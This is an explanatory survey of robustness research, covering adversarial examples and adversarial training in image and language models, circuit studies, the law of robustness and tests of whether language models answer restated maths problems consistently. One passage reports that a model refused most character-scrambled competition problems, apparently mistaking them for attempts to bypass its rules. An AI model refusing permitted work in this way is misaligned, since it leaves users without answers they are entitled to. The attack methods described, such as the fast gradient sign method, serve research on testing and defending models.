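Elimadi started with GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, and continued training several copies on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had standard training. The others were trained to be robust by also seeing versions of the text in which an algorithm had slightly shifted the numbers that represent the words. In the main comparison, attacking the models with such shifts raised the robust model's error by 0.36 and the standard model's by 1.64. Both models remained over 99% accurate on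 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

To count features, Elimadi trained a second network to describe each model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. On the name task, 1,196 features were active in the robust model and 1,612 in the standard one, a reduction of 26%. The size of the circuit depended on how faithful it had to be:

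| Connections needed for a faithfulness of | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 512 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Robust model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

So the robust model had a smaller circuit only at high faithfulness. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model needed about half as many connections as the robust one, although Elimadi considers anything below 85% too incomplete to count as a circuit. Plausibly, the standard model gets most of its performance from a few strong connections and the rest from thousands of weak ones, and adversarial training removes many of the weak ones. If so, a study that stops at 85% would miss the difference.

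The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks and in a pair trained on different text. But the two models were equally good only on this task. On a second task, completing a range of years, the robust model was noticeably worse, so it could have had fewer active features there because it performed worse.

### Does the circuit depend on the examples used to find it?

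Researchers also need data to find a circuit in a trained network, and a different set of examples can lead them to a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the result. Such a circuit may therefore describe just the examples rather than the network.

They solve this by running the search many times on random subsets of the examples. In the default version for images, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of a given run. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of 1,000 runs and stays out if it is missing from more than 95%. Components in between count as undecided and are also left out.

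The random deletions are what make a guarantee possible. Suppose someone adds one example to the set. Sixty per cent of the time a run deletes it again, and the result is the same as before. The new example can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, and a component with 95% support still has at least 55%. With two new examples, a run deletes both only 36% of the time, so up to 64% of the votes could change and the majority is no longer safe. In general, if each run deletes examples with probability p and components need a share τ of the votes, the guarantee covers r changes as long as

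pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

The same rule applies to removing or replacing examples. For 95% support and 59 changes, p has to be about 99%, which is practical only with a large set of examples.

The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the usual method. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, they were as accurate with 58% fewer connections. In a network that classifies photographs, they reached 95% accuracy with a third of the components, while the usual method's circuits reached 83% with 70%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, they scored 94%, compared with 7% for the full network.

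That last comparison makes the circuits look better than they are. The researchers tested each image circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The method may also leave out shortcuts that the network has learned. In the circuit for digital watches, the undecided components, which the method leaves out, responded mostly to things such as hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard these as spurious, and they probably aren't part of the concept of a watch, but the network may well use them to recognise watches.

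A guarantee against a few changed examples also provides little assurance about very different inputs. Li and colleagues forced all the attention heads in their bracket networks to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effect on the strings that separate the two rules was substantial. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly related, so a component can look unimportant on familiar inputs but matter a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

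Even so, the networks' behaviour on ordinary strings helped predict whether they would reject improperly nested ones. Some heads responded differently at positions where there had been more closing brackets than opening ones so far. Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the improperly nested strings, although about a third of the networks that rejected them had no such head. Surprisingly, disabling one common type of these heads made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely, so such a head could indicate that a network had learned the rule without helping to apply it.

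### What the data leave open

All 270 bracket networks were trained on the same strings, so the strings don't explain the differences between them. Depth mattered most, as no single-layer network learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks tended towards it more than three-layer ones. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. When Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on the same task, every one rejected more than 60% of the improperly nested strings.

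Weight decay also affected the outcome, pushing networks with one or three layers towards counting and networks with two layers towards nesting. If weight decay favours simple solutions, then which rule is simpler depends on the architecture.

Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 single-layer networks accepted an improperly nested string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues think the rule is a leftover circuit from early in training, which the networks learned to suppress on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones.

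Chance also affects which circuit is learned. Even with the same architecture, settings and training strings, changing only the random initial weights or the order of the examples could change the share of test strings rejected by more than 90 percentage points. The right data can overcome this randomness, as it did for the 100 networks that all learned to count, but typical data may not. Yet most circuit studies examine only one trained model, according to Biderman and colleagues.

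Finally, the training method can favour one solution over another. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied images of coloured digits in which the colour was a shortcut to the right label. Networks learned to use the colour quickly and the digit's shape only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour, whereas random noise in the images increased it. Their theory predicts that gradient descent on the whole dataset at once mainly strengthens the part of the network that detects the shortcut, while small-batch training mainly strengthens the part that detects the digit. The theory assumes these two parts already exist and are separate, so it does not explain how they form.

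## Why do tiny changes fool image classifiers, and does more data help?

An image classifier can misclassify a picture that looks exactly like one it classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network. In one set of photographs, changes too small to notice made the network AlexNet classify every one as an ostrich.

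Random noise does much less damage than changes designed to fool the network. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the researchers cut a network's accuracy to 0% with designed changes of about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

Images altered to fool one network can also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool one network, and a smaller network misclassified 20% of them. Stronger random noise caused no errors in the smaller network. Some altered images also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images, so the weakness can't just be an accident of one training run.

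### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that tiny changes can fool even a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a positive sum means "cat". Suppose also that a photograph of a cat scores 5.

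An attacker now lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255, about 3% of the range, and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 9.6. The new score is −4.6, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat".

In general, if the attacker can change each of n values by ε and the weights have an average size of m, the score can move by ε × m × n. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and their total would grow with √n instead of n. In this example, it would typically be about 0.17. This is why random noise is so much weaker than an attack of the same size.

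For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues calculate how the error changes with each pixel, then move every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that raises the error. This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

One explanation is that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones. The evidence for this is mixed. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and the explanation depends on the original and altered images lying on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that in practice they don't, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Still, the effects of many small pixel changes can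 add up without perfect linearity, as long as most of them push the output the same way.

Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that deep networks, unlike linear ones, can at least represent functions that resist such attacks, although ordinary training doesn't require them to learn such a function.

### Patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training would make a network depend on such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the network depends on them because they are useful. Suppose a barely visible texture makes some weighted sum of the pixels equal 0.02 in every photograph of a cat and −0.02 in every photograph of a dog. The sum then predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can turn a cat's 0.02 into −0.01.

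The paper defines a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With the label y set to 1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. In the texture example, the attack lowers the average from 0.02 to −0.01, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for relying on useful features whether or not they are robust.

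To test this account, the researchers trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They altered each training image imperceptibly so that an ordinary network would put it in another class, then labelled it with that class. In one version, they chose the new class by a fixed rule (every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "deer"), so every label looked wrong to a person.

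A new network trained on these images got 43.7% of the ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from the visible shapes, it would have called a normal dog a cat, so it must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned also applied to real photographs. When the researchers chose the new classes at random instead of by a fixed rule, the accuracy was 63.3%. The 43.7% result is better evidence because random labels can still carry a little information about the visible shapes, which helps the network. Under the fixed rule, relying on the shapes would lower its score.

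They also tried removing the brittle patterns. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until a robust network responded to both in the same way. The new images mainly contained features that the robust network used. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attack, even though the training included no attacks. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance. The vulnerability therefore comes partly from the data, because training on it reinforces brittle patterns as much as sturdy ones.

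This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar patterns. But it doesn't cover every case, because Preetum Nakkiran, as Ilyas and colleagues note, constructed adversarial examples that contain no generally useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

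The brittle patterns may be real properties of cats and dogs that people can't perceive, or artefacts of how the photographs were produced. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses this philosophical question and describes experiments in which people shown certain adversarial images agreed with the machine's labels more often than chance. People may therefore be somewhat sensitive to some of the patterns.

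### The law of robustness

One possible remedy is to limit how quickly the output can change as the input changes. A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of distance between inputs, like the limit M in the staircase proof. Suppose a network outputs 1 for an image of a cat, and the label changes only if the output drops below 0. An attacker then has to move the image by a distance of at least 1/L. That distance is 1 when L = 1, but when L = 100, moving the image by 0.01 may be enough.

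Fitting n examples normally takes about n adjustable parameters, just as solving n equations takes about n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting them smoothly takes far more. If the inputs have d dimensions and the function has p parameters, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

To keep L near 1, p has to be about n × d. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, which makes about 154 million parameters, compared with 50,000 for an ordinary fit. Sizes in between give these bounds:

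| Parameters | Smallest possible L, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is 1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small L is close to its average on almost all of them. Such a function can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so there is at least one label that it gives to a random input with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n examples is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so unless p is at least about nd/L², any of them is very unlikely to fit. Rearranging this condition gives the law.

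Isoperimetry holds for idealised data such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. The theorem requires that the labels contain some noise, that the function fit the training data closely enough to memorise part of that noise, and that the parameter values be of reasonable size. Under these conditions a smooth fit requires a large network, but training a large network may not produce one.

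Real photographs vary much less than 3,072 independent numbers would, so the relevant dimension is probably far smaller. If it were 30 for CIFAR-10, the law would require only 1.5 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Bubeck and Sellke guess that robust models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. They call this whole discussion highly speculative.

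In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) drop the assumption about the inputs and obtain a weaker bound, √(n/p), for any data in a bounded region. Under that bound, about n parameters might be enough. They report that networks with about a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10, and that 10 to 100 million are enough for ImageNet, at least a hundred times fewer than Bubeck and Sellke's guess. The CIFAR-10 figure doesn't settle which bound is more realistic, because the original law gives about the same number if the relevant dimension is 20 or 30.

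Wu and colleagues also prove that L must be at least on the order of n^(1/d) for a model of any size. More data can therefore make a smooth fit harder. As more examples fill a bounded region, they get closer together, and a function that fits their noisy labels has to change more steeply between them. This is irrelevant with 3,072 dimensions, where even L = 2 would take about 2^3,072 examples. With ten dimensions, the bound is about 3 for 50,000 examples and about 4.7 for five million. Stopping training before the model fits the noise could avoid the problem.

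### Does a smooth fit protect new images?

A smooth fit can still be useless on new images. To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke build a function with a smooth bump on each training example. The function has the right value at the centre of each bump and falls to zero at a distance of 1. It needs about n × d parameters and has a small L, but it only stores the training examples and outputs zero for any image far from all of them.

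They call the connection between smooth fitting and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, make some progress on it. One step in their argument bounds the harm that an attack can do. If the attacker can move each image by a distance of at most ρ, then

error under attack ≤ (√(ordinary error) + Lρ)²

where both errors are average squared errors. With an ordinary error of 0.04 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.09 if L = 1, but could be as high as 0.49 if L = 5. They use this inequality for training images, but the same reasoning works for new ones. So smoothness limits how much an attack can add to the ordinary error on new images, but doesn't make the ordinary error small. The bump function fails because its ordinary error on new images is large.

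More and colleagues then prove that if L × ρ is small enough, a model that has fitted noise must do worse on attacked new images than on attacked training images. From this they derive lower bounds on L. The bound for all smooth functions has the same n^(1/d) form that Wu and colleagues found, while the bound for functions with a low error under attack also depends on ρ. Their argument doesn't involve the number of parameters, and they leave experiments to future work, so it remains open whether making a network larger makes it robust on new images.

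### Training on attacked images

The main defence in practice is adversarial training, the method that produced the robust copies of GPT-2 Small. Ideally, it would minimise the worst error an attacker could cause within a set limit, averaged across inputs. Finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, so engineers use approximate attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with equal weight on the original images and on versions altered by their one-step method. The error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

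Later methods use a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps and, after each one, cuts any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. With ten steps, a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Faster versions can fail in a way that is easy to miss. In one experiment in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a fast method got 80% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right but 0% under attack.

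The measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the test. The standard test, AutoAttack, combines several attacks. The same paper reports a network with 51% accuracy under a single 50-step attack but only 42% under AutoAttack, so a defence that works against one attack may not work as well against others.

### How far scaling goes on CIFAR-10

Because CIFAR-10 is small, researchers can test how far adversarial training improves with scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out 238 training runs. To fit their formulas, they used networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and up to 100 million synthetic images, which generative models had produced to resemble CIFAR-10. One of the formulas was

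error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the error that would remain if both were unlimited. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Better synthetic images lowered E, so data quality affected the lowest achievable error as well as how quickly the error fell.

Guided by these formulas, they trained a network that classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 per value. The AutoAttack result beat the previous best by about 3 percentage points. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, so most of the robustness didn't depend on having the real photographs.

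The formulas predict that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which would keep 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 busy for about 3,000 years. That estimate assumes the training methods of 2024, and a method a thousand times as efficient would take about three years on the same chips. The estimate also extrapolates a long way, since the best network took on the order of 10^21 operations, a billion times fewer.

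Part of the remaining gap came from a flaw in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network and, on average, classified only about 64% correctly. Assuming people would also correctly classify every image the network did, human accuracy on the full test is about 90%, which matches the predicted limit. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly matched their labels. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

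Without these images, the network's accuracy is 79.5% and human accuracy is 96.5%. The comparison favors people, because the attack targeted the network. Even so, a 17-point gap on such small, simple pictures is a serious failure.

This study can't confirm or refute the law of robustness, because the law covers only networks that memorise the noise in their training data. The best network trained on 300 million different synthetic images but used each at most about twice, so it probably memorised little of the noise. For a network that did memorise it, the law would require nearly a trillion parameters if every pixel value counted as a dimension.

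Research on the benchmark has continued with smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an addition to adversarial training that raised a small network's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 5 points. As with most such defences, accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly.

### More data or a larger model?

The CIFAR-10 study trained networks specifically to resist attack, but most image models have no such training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined whether ordinary growth in data makes models more robust. They compared 36 existing models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images.

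Their attacks were visible, unlike the tiny pixel changes above, and included shifts in colour and brightness, half-transparent geometric patterns, natural-looking damage to the image and artistic renditions. The attacks didn't use the models' weights or search for the worst possible change, so they were considerably weaker than AutoAttack in that respect. An attack's success rate is the percentage of images that a model classified correctly at first and got wrong after the change.

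With x as the number of training images, the best fit for data alone was

success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(x)

Ten times as much data therefore goes with a success rate about 3.2 points lower. Across the whole range, the formula gives:

| Training images | Predicted success rate of attacks |
|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 36.3% |
| 142 million | 29.8% |
| 22 billion | 22.8% |

An 18,000-fold increase in data lowers the rate by only 13.5 points. Lowering it to 10% would take about 260 trillion images, according to the formula.

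Even this overstates the benefit of data, because larger models usually train on more images (the correlation was 0.59). Considered alone, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a drop of 13.4 points. When the researchers fitted model size and data together, the drop was 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters and only 0.46 for ten times as many images. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would gain about 2 points. These estimates are rough because they come from 36 models that also differ in design and training method, but there is little sign that more images alone help much.

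The choice of images seems to matter more. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images without labels. Attacks on it succeeded only 10.3% of the time, while the joint formula predicts about 20% for a model of its size trained on that much data. It slightly outperformed models of similar size trained on 155 times as many images from the web.

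Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the data. That is plausible, but DINOv2 also has its own training method, and careful data selection isn't the only way to beat the trend. The formula predicts a rate of about 30% for SwinV2, which was trained on 14 million labelled images, but the actual rate was 16.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to its architecture and training procedure. A fair test of data selection would train the same network on selected and unselected images.

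### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Researchers have run a controlled test of a different question, how training data affects robustness to natural changes in images. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, and trained it on 400 million pairs from the web. CLIP was unusually robust to natural changes in the test images. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs collected in nearly the same way as the original, while CLIP models lose about 6.

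Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of images, the kinds of images, captions during training, text prompts during testing, and the matching objective. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on a new test set minus the accuracy typical of models that did equally well on the original test set. If ImageNet models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet typically get 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that gets 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

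To test how training on language affects robustness, researchers recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some models on the captions and others on ordinary class labels for the same photographs. Robustness followed much the same trend in both groups, and neither group came close to CLIP.

They then tried the reverse, keeping a more varied set of images and removing almost all the language. They started from a network trained on 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions. Then they fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using only that name as a label. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the Flickr photographs and captions got 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

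Different prompts and other matching objectives didn't explain the difference either. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images by showing that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. This left the variety of the images as the main cause. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had sorted into classes.

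The experiments are convincing for the models they cover, but those models were much smaller and less accurate than the original CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The study also excluded adversarial changes, and robustness to natural shifts doesn't always carry over to other kinds of change. In the comparison of 36 models, most CLIP models were less robust than expected from the amount of their training data.

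### Which changes remain hard?

Both studies suggest that adding more randomly sampled images of the same kind does little for robustness, while adding images that vary in relevant ways can improve it considerably. But a network may generalise from one kind of variation and not from another. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks were then robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours.

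Six people also viewed photographs with the most disruptive pattern and classified over 93% correctly at every strength of the pattern. At the highest strength, even the best of the five models misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised. The comparison used only ten easily distinguished classes, so the task was easy for the models too.

Worst-case pixel changes are even harder to address with more data. A larger collection of photographs contains almost none of them, because an attacker computes each one for a particular network. Adversarial training can add them to the training data, but only in the kinds and sizes its designers chose in advance. The best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 misclassified about one in five valid images even when tested against exactly the kind of change it had trained on.

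## Do language models give the same answer when a problem is restated?

Restating a problem tests a language model much as altering a photograph tests an image classifier. Researchers change the names, wording, layout or irrelevant details of a question without changing the reasoning it requires, then check whether the model still gets it right. Unlike the changes in most attacks on image classifiers, these are easy to see and aren't designed to fool one particular network.

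Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some changes to the question should leave that answer alone, and others should alter it:

| Change to the question | Right response |
|---|---|
| Oliver becomes Maria | 190 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 |
| Friday's number is 50 instead of 44 | 208 |
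| Oliver then gives away 20 kiwis | 170 |
| The text leaves out Saturday's number | The question can't be answered |

A model that had memorised 190 would answer correctly when the name changed or the small kiwis were added, but would get every other change in the table wrong. A model that used every number in its calculation would handle a new number for Friday but give the wrong answer when the small kiwis were added. A robust model has to be correct whether or not the change affects the answer.

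### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school maths problems. These are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables and set conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each problem and tested 25 models on them.

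They also made a set of questions, each with an added clause that looked relevant but wasn't. The kiwi question comes from this set, and the added clause is the one about five smaller kiwis. Llama3-8B and o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, both subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
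| Gemma2-9B | 85.3 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 94.9 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, about 65 points. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt generally didn't recover the lost accuracy, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

Other versions added clauses that should change the answer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. Adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers that to $18. Across all the templates, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82% to 65% with one extra clause and to 45% with two, while o1-preview's scores stayed between 92% and 96%.

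Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. Their results fit that hypothesis but also fit others. Extra steps make a question harder for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, and the other drops in accuracy have since turned out to be partly caused by the test itself.

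### Are the restated problems really equivalent?

The drop in accuracy from new names and numbers is the weaker finding. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). After allowing for some templates being harder than others, they found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers, and when the researchers took this into account, the effect was no longer significant in four of those eight.

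They found signs of several causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and an interpreter did the calculations, so it seemed to have trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Only two models seemed to depend purely on learned patterns. But a drop that isn't statistically significant could still be real, because there were only 100 original questions, so a three-point gap is a difference of three questions.

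Another problem is that a reasonable reader might think the irrelevant clauses matter. For example, mentioning that some kiwis are small could suggest that Oliver doesn't want them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether this explains the drops in accuracy. The original clauses had not been released, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. On the full set, the drops were about as large as in 2024. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

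The GPT-4o result is the most informative. That model dates from 2024, so its drop must have disappeared because of the choice of clauses rather than newer training. But the filter was strict. It rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader would ignore when asked about today's price. If GPT-5.5 tends to reject whatever misleads language models, it removed hard cases along with ambiguous ones. Some of the original failures were also plain mistakes. One question gave current prices and asked what Liam should pay now. It also mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly subtracted 10%.

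Even a simple rewording can change a problem by accident. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, reworded 130 high-school problems and tried to keep every number and answer the same. In their main example, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio between them would be the same if Denali gained 4x dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali, so

(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x)

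and x is 5. In the reworded version, Alice has 16 first editions, Bob has 12 signed copies, and Bob gives y signed copies to Alice. But signed copies need not be first editions. If they aren't, Alice still has 16 first editions after the gift, the right-hand side becomes 16/(12 − y), and y is 8. The answer key still says 5, so a model that took the question literally would lose the point.

Irrelevant text may do more harm on difficult problems. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not narrow the gap. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data, so readers can't easily check whether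 the passages are irrelevant.

### Scrambled competition problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, in 13 ways. To avoid ambiguity, they used only changes that a short program can undo. Some changes reversed the order of the words, or of the letters within each word. Others alternated the words of two problems, wrote the text back and forth across a grid, or inserted "not not" before adjectives. When a change needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule, and the model had to recover the original problem before solving it.

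Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused the vast majority of prompts that rearranged individual characters. The researchers suspect its safety filters mistook these prompts for attempts to bypass its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

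Much of the remaining drop in accuracy probably comes from decoding the text rather than from the mathematics. Scattering the letters breaks up the usual tokens, so the model receives a completely different input. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% of the same problems when it ran up and down the columns. Models also had a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer. On one grid task, the open-weight model Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved none of the problems.

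In a second experiment, which required no decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated, unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last answer. Every open-weight model, from 7 billion to 120 billion weights, became less accurate when it had to solve other problems first, while the proprietary models were less affected. A model's earlier work can therefore lower its accuracy even on an unaltered problem.

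The researchers attribute this to attention to earlier problems. While some of the models worked on a fourth problem, their middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the previous three. The researchers propose letting a model summarise its progress and clear away old working. That seems sensible, but the measurements don't establish that the stray attention caused the errors. A test would be to block attention to the earlier problems and see whether accuracy recovers.

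### Does writing code make the answers steadier?

If a model's reasoning is fragile, the Program-Aided Language approach might help, because an interpreter does the calculation. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, compared three methods on 1,000 pairs of original and modified GSM-Symbolic questions, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on modified versions | Right on original only | Right on modified only |
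|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One complete program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Code written and run in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Writing one complete program was the least robust method, but the differences were small and not statistically significant (p = 0.096). A single template also accounts for about half of the gap between 18 and 31. On that template's 11 modified versions, the single-program method failed nine times and written reasoning failed twice.

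The errors show why having the model write code does not guarantee a correct answer. In one question, Mike writes to three pen pals, sends each of them two five-page letters a week, and takes six minutes per page. He therefore writes 30 pages in 180 minutes, or three hours a week. The step-by-step code method answered six hours on all eight copies of the original question, apparently because the model also counted the letters that Mike receives. The interpreter did the multiplication correctly, but it could not detect that the program described the wrong situation, because it received only the program.

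Code helps when arithmetic is the weak point, as it did for Phi-2, but Haiku 4.5 could already do sums at this level. Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, likewise found no uniform benefit. They gave five models the same algebra problems as stories, as equations and as equations in words. Writing code greatly improved some models that had done badly when they had to answer without showing their working. But it didn't consistently narrow the gap between the formats, and it widened it for Llama 3.3. It also introduced new failures, such as programs that crashed or broke the required format.

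### How much change does it take?

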